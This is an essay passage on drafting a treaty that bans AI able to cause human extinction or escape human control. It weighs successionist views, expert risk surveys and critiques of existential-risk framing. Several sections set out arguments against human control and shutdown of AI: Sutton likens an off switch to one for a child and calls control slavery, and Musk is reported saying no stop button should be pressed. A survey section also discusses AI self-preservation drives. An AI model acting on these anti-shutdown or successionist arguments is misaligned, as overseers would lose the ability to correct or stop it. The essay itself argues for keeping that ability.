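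Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, also compares AI to children. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned their child off if it did the wrong thing. He also said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and said people should embrace it with courage and pride.

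Sutton gave a fuller argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and that people do not agree on how to run the world. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to AI-enhanced humans, is inevitable.

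Sutton's argument is stronger as a prediction than as a recommendation, because people can reasonably try to postpone something inevitable, as doctors do with death. Governments could also make its first premise, that humanity has no common position on this question, false. If the main AI powers agreed on a survival minimum and enforced it, humanity would have a common position, and the rest of the argument would fail. Sutton can reply that no such agreement will last, but the record of arms control only partly supports that political claim.

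The comparison with children has limits as well. Parents have no right to raise a child who will displace everybody else's children. Societies also keep the power to stop adults who attack others, which is roughly the kind of control at issue here.

The philosopher Nick Land reached a harsher version in the 1990s. According to Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), which summarises an essay on him by the philosopher Vincent Lê, Land attacks human narcissism and argues that everyone dies, none of our ideals will survive, and capitalism is building the superintelligence that will end the species. The fact that our ideals will not last forever may be a reason for modesty, but it gives nobody a reason to end them sooner.

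Successionism also has a small organised following. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York in September 2025 on designing a "worthy successor", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, argues that people who build a technology they think might kill everyone need a way to feel good about their work, and can find one in the belief that replacement would be progress. That may be true of some of them, but a comforting belief can still be correct, so the arguments for successionism need answers.

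### Whether an AI takeover would lose most of the future's value

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum defends the more limited claim that the usual utilitarian argument for delaying AI doesn't work without an extra assumption. The usual argument is that extinction would destroy nearly all future value while a delay would lose only a little time, so even a small reduction in the risk justifies waiting. The post accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that wipes out all complex life. But AI systems that replaced humanity could build a civilisation across many galaxies. If those systems had well-being, an impartial utilitarian would have to count it, and most of the future's value might survive the takeover.

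The post concludes that supporters of delay rely on a preference for the human species, which utilitarians claim not to have. It compares a takeover to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone alive also dies and is replaced. It accepts that killing everyone now alive would be terrible, but argues that they also have something to lose from delay. In a reply to a reader, the writer supposed that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, so if AI could have saved them all, the pause would result in 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population. On those figures, each year of delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile.

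That calculation favors AI. It assumes that, without a pause, medicine would eliminate every cause of death by the time the pause would have begun, and that a pause on the most dangerous systems would also stop medical research. It also leaves out future people, although the rest of the argument depends on counting future AI systems.

Other readers questioned whether an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one, and one called the assumption far too strong. The writer answered that nobody had shown it would be worth less, and that with so little evidence people should suspend judgement. But suspending judgement is a reason to wait, because people can end a delay once they learn more about whether AI systems are conscious, whereas they can't reverse a takeover. An impartial utilitarian who is unsure should be willing to accept some delay to get that information.

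Readers also argued that future generations of people are much more likely than AI systems to share our values, because they will inherit our genes and culture. The writer replied that AI systems learn from human data, and asked whether the argument would sound as good if it were about "North American values". The comparison is uncomfortable, but it is a stronger objection to governments that claim to speak for humanity than to the idea that people may care about their own kind.

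The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended that idea in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that a person who heard their reasons could still properly ask, "Which side are you on?" Vox makes the related argument against successionists that value is always value to someone, so nobody can measure humanity's worth from the standpoint of the universe.

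If the Forum post is right, utilitarians need evidence about whether AIs have experiences, and what kind, to justify preventing an AI takeover. Contractualists, nationalists and people who simply object to being killed do not need that evidence. The post therefore weakens one argument for the survival minimum but gives most of the minimum's supporters no reason to abandon it.

### Rejecting survival, human control or control over AI's interests

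Some people accept human survival as a goal and give up only on human control. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than what he feared most, "which is that we might all die". He could sincerely sign the half of the sample clause about survival, but he would regard the half about control as impossible to keep.

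Some people who reject human control disagree about means. They think a wise AI ruler would protect people, or that no other arrangement is feasible once superintelligence exists. The argument that gives utilitarians a reason to support human control for now also applies to them. A mistake about the AI's values could be permanent, so even someone who hopes for an eventual handover has a reason to wait until people can check what they are handing power to.

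Another objection is that control might wrong the AI system itself. Sutton has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* If such a system can suffer or have plans of its own, a permanent off switch looks like a threat to it. Nobody can yet establish whether any AI system has such interests, so the objection deserves consideration but is not a decisive reason to reject human control.

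The survival minimum requires only that some people could still stop a system. It leaves open when shutting the system down would be justified, so it is a weaker claim than the one Sutton attacks. Similarly, states have the power to imprison their citizens, and decent states limit that power by law without giving it up. A simpler way to avoid the conflict is not to build such a system yet. Anyone who thinks that a powerful AI system would deserve its freedom, and that a free one might kill people, has two good reasons to wait.

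### Dissenters with influence over AI

Sutton is the clearest example of an influential successionist, because he states the view under his own name and is a researcher at Keen Technologies, an AI company. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Vox discusses the accusation, but the story comes largely from Musk.

Musk's position has become harder to interpret. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was *not* just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, records that the cognitive scientist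 Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post does not say that people should die out, and International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still expresses concern about safety.

The evidence that Musk has given up on human control is stronger. *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, reports that he called it an illusion to think people could control a superintelligence far cleverer than themselves, and said nobody should press a stop button even if one existed. He expected extraordinary abundance but admitted that the risk of extinction was not zero.

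Whether Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejects human control is disputed. In November 2026, Axios reported executives' complaints that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which is highly critical of him, quotes both the report and Amodei. The claim about people inside Anthropic rests on unnamed sources, and letting an AI make some decisions is very different from letting it make irreversible ones.

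In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the focus on successionists draws attention away from a larger group. Many technology leaders reject replacement by autonomous machines but hope to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. Some expect ordinary humans to live alongside posthumans, which Torres considers implausible because posthumans would have little reason to keep ordinary humans around. Torres is predicting what would follow from these leaders' plans, and acknowledges that Amodei, one of the examples, would probably never say publicly that humans should die out.

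No reliable survey shows how common successionism is among AI developers. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular in the field, said 5–10% of them would accept being supplanted, but gave no source. No survey supports Torres's claim that approximately everyone on Earth opposes rule by AI, either.

### Four questions for a drafter

A drafter who meets a dissenting view can first ask whether its holders oppose killing people against their will. If they do, they can probably support a ban on AI that could kill everyone, provided that the text does not also require them to praise humanity's future. The drafter can then ask whether they reject the goal of human survival or only the means of securing it. People who want humanity to survive but think that AI should govern it, or who would accept a high risk to get the benefits of AI, may accept a ban on irreversible handovers that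 is reviewed when better evidence arrives.

The drafter should then ask whether the dissenters could act alone. Antinatalists need the whole world to agree with them, but a company that rejects human control needs only staff, money and computers to act on its view.

| View | Opposes involuntary killing? | End or means? | Could a few people act on it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antinatalism | Yes | End | No |
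| Negative utilitarianism | Usually, often for practical reasons | End | Only by violence |
| Voluntary human extinction | Yes | End | No |
| Violent ecological or apocalyptic groups | No | End | Possibly, with biological weapons |
| Successionism | Some do, others would accept it | End | Yes, if they build advanced AI |
| Willingness to let AI rule | Yes | Means | Yes, if they build advanced AI |
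| Concern for AI systems' own interests | Yes | Means | Yes, if they build advanced AI |

A treaty can therefore regulate what developers are able to do, regardless of what most dissenters believe. The same rules would apply to all engineers, including those who admire Moravec.

The last question is whether it is fair to overrule the people who still object. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls looked for agreement only among *reasonable* views. Reasonable people, in his sense, offer fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They also accept that honest people can disagree because evidence is complicated and experiences differ, so they don't use state power to impose their whole philosophy.

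Calling a view unreasonable just because it rejects human survival would beg the question. Rawls's test is how people treat those who disagree with them. Benatar passes because he tries to persuade people and rules out killing them. A developer who would build humanity's replacement without asking anybody fails, however sophisticated the reasons, as does a government that would seize control of the world in the name of safety.

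A successionist might object that a ban also imposes a philosophy, since it stops them from creating what they regard as the best possible future. But under a ban they would have to wait and could keep arguing for a change in the rules, whereas if they acted first, nobody would be able to argue for a different outcome.

A harder objection is that Rawls's test concerns fair terms between persons but does not determine who counts as a person. If AI systems had interests, they would also have a claim to fair terms, and an agreement among humans alone would have left them out. Calling Sutton unreasonable would not answer this objection. Drafters could state that the parties are human governments acting for people now alive, and agree to reconsider how people may treat AI systems if evidence of such interests emerges, while keeping the power to stop those systems.

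## Checking the survival framing for hidden commitments

Successionists reject human survival as a goal. Other critics want humanity to survive but distrust the people who talk most about it. They suspect that appeals to survival bring in a particular ethics or viewpoint, shift attention in ways that suit powerful companies, and give governments an excuse for extreme measures. If these critics are right, the survival minimum assumes more than it appears to, and a government that signed the sample clause might be accepting commitments the clause doesn't state.

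### The ethics inside the definition

In *Democratising Risk* (2021, revised 2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the study of existential risk grew out of the *techno-utopian approach*, their name for a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in people becoming beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, people should do what they expect to be best for the distant future.

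Together, these beliefs imply that if future computers could run vast numbers of happy simulated people, losing that future would outweigh almost anything that could happen to people now. Bostrom wrote that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. He also thought that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe.

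Cremer and Kemp use surveys to argue that few people think like this. In one, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and total utilitarians must be fewer still. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and their median age was in the early thirties. This evidence is rather thin, since philosophers don't represent people in general, and an association's membership doesn't show how many outsiders agree with it. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanism, and ask for more surveys and public deliberation. Still, it would be surprising if most people held all three beliefs.

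More abstract definitions do not solve the problem. Ord, whose definition refers only to humanity's potential, suggests that people first make themselves safe and then reflect together on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. They also complain that Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe without explaining why farming matters so much. The vagueness has also confused the public. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

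As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose studying how likely extinction is separately from whether it would be bad and which kinds of society are good. A toxicologist can measure a lethal dose without a theory of why death is bad. Similarly, scientists with very different values could work together to study how a pandemic might kill everyone.

The best reply to Cremer and Kemp's criticism is that it does not apply to a ban on human extinction, as they largely concede. They think most people would agree that extinction is worth avoiding, and that serious disagreement starts beyond that point. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.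 They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on prevention. Cost-benefit analysis makes ethical assumptions too, since it adds up gains and losses across different people. But governments already use it for roads and flood defences, and voters can accept it without caring about the distant future.

Loss of control is harder to separate from ethics, because whether it would be bad for machines to run society depends on what kind of society is good. Critch and Krueger's test is better for people with different values because whether any group of people could still stop a particular system is mostly a factual question.

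### Whose catastrophe counts

Discussions of existential risk tend to imagine a single event that kills everyone, such as an asteroid strike or an attack by a hostile superintelligence. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, object that the harm a hazard does also depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are. They argue that AI already threatens people in poorer countries as seriously as superintelligence is said to threaten everyone.

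Singh and Vale give military, economic and environmental examples. Rich countries develop partly autonomous weapons and use them mostly in the Middle East and Africa. Chatbots are replacing call-centre workers in countries with weak social safety nets. One industry estimate put the bots' share of use at under 10% before the pandemic and almost 25% in early 2021. The mining and electronic waste that go with AI also fall most heavily on poorer countries. Singh and Vale borrow Karin Kuhlemann's idea that some risks are "sexy" because they are easy to picture, arrive suddenly, involve technology and belong neatly to one academic field, none of which applies to a rubbish dump that slowly poisons a neighbourhood.

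Singh and Vale give no estimates to support their claim that these harms are as great as extinction. A drone strike can kill a family, and a chatbot can leave one without an income, but neither by itself threatens a whole society's existence. Their point about exposure is stronger. An engineered pandemic that did not cause extinction would probably kill far more people in countries with few hospitals, and a standard based only on whether the species survived would not reflect that difference.

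The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte raises a more fundamental objection. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, he points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecological collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that others dread from climate change. Whyte (2019) recounts in *climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* that in the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi people to move about 1,000 miles from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adapt quickly to a very different climate. A speaker on a University of Oxford podcast (2026) likewise said that for many colonised peoples, "the ending has already happened". In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte warns that stories about a coming apocalypse can erase peoples whose societies colonial violence has already transformed.

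Bostrom's early work gives this objection some support. He classified the annihilation of several Native American nations as a "local" risk rather than an existential one. He later captioned a graph of world population with the remark that two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. The caption is accurate, but *Endgame Philosophy* criticises him for using the graph to settle which events count as existential.

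A ban on human extinction protects every people, and nobody has to deny past catastrophes to sign it. The Genocide Convention of 1948 already prohibits the destruction of a people, so a new treaty does not have to repeat it. But people still have to choose which catastrophe deserves a new treaty, and their choice depends partly on what they fear. A rich country that is unlikely to be invaded may have few disasters left to fear besides extinction. A preamble that called AI the first threat to any people's existence would be false, and would give many governments a good reason not to sign.

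### Who benefits from the warnings

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the Berlin-based organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) attack the broad appeal that makes a survival minimum attractive. They describe an "illusion of neutrality" in which longtermists' priorities look impartial because nearly everyone agrees that the disasters they focus on are bad. They argue that this focus draws attention to imagined catastrophes and away from present harms, which are harder to quantify and raise awkward questions about who should give something up. They add that multiplying a small probability by a huge number of future people makes any violation of rights today look trivial.

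People may agree about survival partly because nobody has yet told them what they will have to give up for it. This possibility is a serious challenge to the idea of a thin aim.

Loi and colleagues add that the focus on extinction suits AI companies. If AI stays controllable, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. The companies can therefore fund safety research and look responsible without answering for harms that threaten their business now. Loi and colleagues also cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, has directed to AI safety research. One of its fellows joined the staff of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but not that the fellow changed any policy.

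*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists other ways that extinction warnings benefit companies. The warnings make a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and they may lead to rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. Academics who repeat the warnings may therefore help the companies without intending to.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps of the accusation, that talk of extinction causes the extra hype and investment and that these draw effort away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investors and worried people at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on the subject, reports experimental evidence from Hoes and Gilardi that stories about existential risk made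 participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

The overview adds that this result does not settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention, which matter more for a treaty. A newspaper reader can worry about two things at once, but a foreign ministry has a limited number of negotiators, and working on extinction leaves them less time for other issues. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

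You can also tell little from a company's motives about whether its warning is true. Firms that sell smoke alarms benefit when people worry about fires, but fires are still a real danger. A binding ban would also affect a company differently from a vague warning. A company forbidden to switch on its most capable system would lose money, but it might welcome an expensive licence that only the biggest firms could afford. A drafter should therefore consider who profits from the rule more than who profits from the discussion.

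### Present harms and extinction as a false choice

People often describe this dispute as a fight between those concerned with discrimination, privacy and working conditions and those concerned with extinction. It became more prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers complained that it neglected the harm companies were already doing.

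Bristow and colleagues call this division a false binary. Both camps want regulation, worry about competitive pressure and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. Many people fit neither stereotype, such as those who take uncontrollable AI seriously but dislike longtermism. Bristow and colleagues use Rawls's distinction between a *concept*, which is general enough for people to share, and a *conception*, which is one detailed interpretation of it. Nearly everyone shares the concept of justice, for example, but people hold rival conceptions of it. Similarly, people can care about AI safety and reject the techno-utopian conception of it.

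That is a good answer to critics who reject the whole subject because of its founders' philosophy. The survival minimum likewise has to keep the concept and leave out any one group's conception of humanity's future.

Present harms may also contribute to future ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the effects of existing AI systems on society and politics could make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues describe one possible chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate and so can't deal with a larger threat. The 2022 paper presents its argument as a first step and leaves the probabilities to later research.

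The connection has a drawback as a reply to Whyte, because it makes the suffering of particular peoples important for how it might affect everyone else. Losing its home was a catastrophe for a Potawatomi family whether or not the loss endangered the human species.

Some of the disagreement is real, as Bristow and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers who study present harms usually think uncontrollable AI is very unlikely, at least in the foreseeable future, and they give priority to people who are already badly off. Researchers who study extinction tend to count everyone who might be affected, including future generations. The two kinds of harm also need different rules. A ban on uncontrollable systems would not help a woman whom a hiring program rejected because of her sex. Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments assign different concerns to different departments, and the international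 equivalent would be separate agreements with separate staff. Some requirements could still cover both kinds of harm, since a company that has to report a system's failures can report discrimination as well as an escape.

### Survival as a reason for exceptional measures

Rawls defended democracy with a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, use it to question whether justice always requires democracy. People who don't know which generation they belong to would want earlier generations to have kept the risk of extinction down. But voters have little reason to learn about complicated dangers or correct their biases, and politicians seeking re-election prefer benefits that arrive before the next election. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimises the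 risk, and conclude that nobody knows which system would.

Porter and Gibbons therefore think Rawls's choosers have a reason to stop treating democracy as a requirement of justice and to let societies experiment. One society might choose its legislators by lottery, and another give better-informed voters more influence. They illustrate the argument with a man at a racecourse who sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in even worse condition, but he has reason to doubt that the colt will win.

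Porter and Gibbons don't claim that any other system would do better than democracy, or that extinction risk outweighs every argument for it. They require any alternative to protect freedom of conscience, fair opportunity and the other basic liberties, which rules out dictatorship. When critics point out that democracies outperform their rivals, Porter and Gibbons answer that those rivals are mostly authoritarian, so the comparison doesn't show how untried liberal systems would perform.

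The racecourse comparison overlooks that a man who backs the wrong horse can back another next week, while citizens who give up the vote may have no peaceful way to get it back. Porter and Gibbons also accept that the same reasoning might count against other basic rights if those rights hindered the prevention of extinction. The best evidence that putting survival first is not neutral is that two philosophers with liberal commitments end up treating political equality as negotiable.

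Cremer and Kemp worry more about governments than about philosophers. They use the term *response risk* for the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do harm. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still underpin much of American surveillance. In response to the threat of nuclear war, the country gave one person, the president, the ability to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp call the habit of reasserting authority through emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. The study doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, because weak governments may rely on emergency powers more.

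Some proposals for preventing extinction would go much further than the Patriot Act. Bostrom has described a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials can send drones or police to stop anyone who seems to be building a devastating weapon. He has also argued that if a country decided to develop a technology that could destroy the biosphere, outside any treaty control, that decision would count as aggression and justify pre-emptively violating its sovereignty. Whyte (2021), in *Against Crisis Epistemology*, notes that colonizers often defended colonialism as a necessary response to a real or perceived crisis.

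Wanting to survive does not mean putting survival above everything else. Most people want to avoid fatal traffic accidents, but they would not accept house arrest to do it. Shulman and Thornley's use of cost-benefit analysis sets a similar limit, because each measure has to be worth what it costs people alive now.

Cremer and Kemp argue that democracy is the safeguard because voters are unlikely to tolerate gambles that might kill them. They note that democracies prevent famines and that citizens' assemblies have recommended ambitious climate policies. Porter and Gibbons would reply that crowds are wise only if their members are competent enough. Neither side can test its claim on human extinction, which has never happened.

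There is also evidence that states can give up a technology without monitoring everyone. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to extend the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of environmental modification, and Cremer and Kemp think it curtailed further research. AI is more useful than weather modification, so giving up its most dangerous forms would be harder. But as long as building the most advanced systems requires large data centres, inspectors can concentrate on a few companies and leave everybody else alone.

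### Four questions about the sample clause

A drafter can use these objections as a checklist for any proposed rule. The table applies it to the clause "No state will permit an AI system that could cause human extinction or escape human control."

| Question | Answer for the sample clause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the harm? | Mainly researchers in a few rich countries | Experts from every region review what counts as an escape |
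| Who pays? | Companies that lose products, and countries that have not yet built advanced AI | Members share the benefits of safe systems |
| Who enforces it? | Each state polices its own companies, but strong states may police others | The text authorises no use of force and no suspension of rights |
| What is left out? | The destruction of one people, mass death short of extinction, discrimination, surveillance | The text says that it does not rank these harms lower |

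Who defined the harm matters even when the definition is good. In Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that powers compete to make their own account of AI risk the unquestioned scientific consensus. On this view, the American emphasis on existential risk from the most advanced models makes American companies indispensable to controlling it. A government that suspects this may reject a clause it would have accepted from a more mixed group of authors.

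An AI agreement would burden some states much more than others. China refused to sign the 1963 test ban, which would have restricted it more than the countries that had already tested their bombs in the atmosphere. A ban on advanced AI could similarly preserve the lead of whoever built the last permitted system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its non-nuclear members access to peaceful nuclear technology to compensate them, and an AI agreement would probably need a similar promise.

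Enforcement is the hardest of the four questions. Once governments have agreed that a certain kind of AI could kill everyone, a powerful state can cite the agreement to justify attacking a weaker one that seems to be building it. A sentence saying that the treaty authorises no use of force would remove that excuse, though it would not stop a determined attacker. The drafters can also say that the clause gives no government emergency powers over its citizens, but they should otherwise leave each country's constitution as it is. If they required elections, for example, authoritarian governments would refuse to sign.

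Cremer and Kemp's criticism shows that "existential catastrophe" is not a neutral term, since its meaning usually depends on an account of what humanity is for. The criticism has less force against a clause about human extinction, which people with very different ideas of the good life already want to avoid. The objections from Singh and Vale, Whyte and AlgorithmWatch also limit the claim to neutrality by showing that choosing this danger for a treaty reflects some people's fears more than others', but they give nobody a reason to allow extinction. The problem of exceptional measures rules out neutrality if survival outranks every other value, because a rule that can override elections or rights favors some views of how people should live over others. A survival minimum can still be neutral between rival values if it is one prohibition among many.

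## Settling how much risk is acceptable

A survival minimum is a prohibition, so its drafters have to say how dangerous an AI system must be before the prohibition applies. The sample clause sets this threshold only with the word "could". Two governments that both fear extinction can still read that word differently. They may disagree about how likely extinction is, or about how likely it would have to be before they gave up the system's benefits.

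Suppose one government thinks a new system has a 1% chance of ending in disaster and would accept up to 5%. A second puts the chance at 10% and would accept up to 20%. A third also puts it at 1% but would accept no more than 0.1%. The first two would approve the system even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten, while the third would ban it. More research could bring the first two estimates together, but it would not reconcile the first government with the third, because they already agree on the estimate.

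### What AI researchers estimate

The most quoted probabilities come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the third survey, in October 2023, drew 2,778 respondents. Each respondent saw only one of three questions about extinction, so fewer than half answered the question behind the widely quoted median of 5%. The table combines figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) with figures from two press reports on the latest survey.

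| Survey and question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023: the same question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023: the same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023: human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2024: all three questions together | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% |

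The median in the fourth row is twice the median in the second, although the outcome in the fourth row cannot be more likely. If people die out because they cannot control AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers, but a few words apparently changed the median answer by as much as two years of news did.

Negotiators could also disagree over whether to use the median or the mean. Most respondents gave low numbers, but a minority gave very high ones, which pulled the mean up to 16.2%. From the same 1,321 answers, a government could quote the 5% median to play down the risk or the mean to stress it.

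For the latest edition, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 answers after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median on the general question doubled to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Just over half gave at least 10%, and about a quarter at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives matching figures. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate the attack on Hugging Face. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

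People often misquote these estimates. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question behind that figure also covers disempowerment, which people might survive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats the journalists' misreading of Ord's one-in-six estimate. The survey's wording suits a minimum of human survival and control because it covers roughly the two outcomes that the minimum forbids, but it doesn't show how researchers divide the 10% between them.

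A high estimate of the risk doesn't commit anyone to a policy, either. Asked in the same survey which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of researchers chose a faster pace than today's, 34% a slower one and 29% the current pace. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Some researchers must therefore think the chance of disaster is substantial and still want to press on, so they disagree with others about how much risk is acceptable.

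### Why experts disagree about the probability

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of the risk. Of the 1,090 people emailed, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference, 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its users can control, while those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

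One of the nine statements bears directly on the sample clause: "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". About a third of the respondents agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29, industry staff 2.71 and academics 2.93. Much of the dispute over whether a system "could" escape human control is therefore about whether people could turn it off. That is encouraging, because engineers can test whether a particular system resists being shut down, but they can't test for extinction.

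Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that systems with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concluded that researchers should start by explaining such concepts better. But people who find an idea far-fetched tend not to read about it, so their scepticism may be why they know less. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, so they are not representative of their profession.

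Persuasion can change people's estimates of existential risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a discussion in which Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% in about an hour. Most people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. The audience had chosen to attend and were told to assume that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks. But an estimate that can rise by 20 points in an hour is a poor basis for a treaty.

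Well-known individuals' estimates are even harder to combine. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99%, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks the probability is effectively zero. Hinton recently called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business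 Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Some of the 50 Nordic researchers and experts that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned agreed with him and declined to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

Forecasters tend to give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events, gave a median of about 0.4%. Lesser disasters get higher odds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster saw a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people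 or do $100 billion in damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Anyone who quotes a probability in a negotiation should therefore have to state which outcome and time period it covers.

### A gamble with eight billion lives

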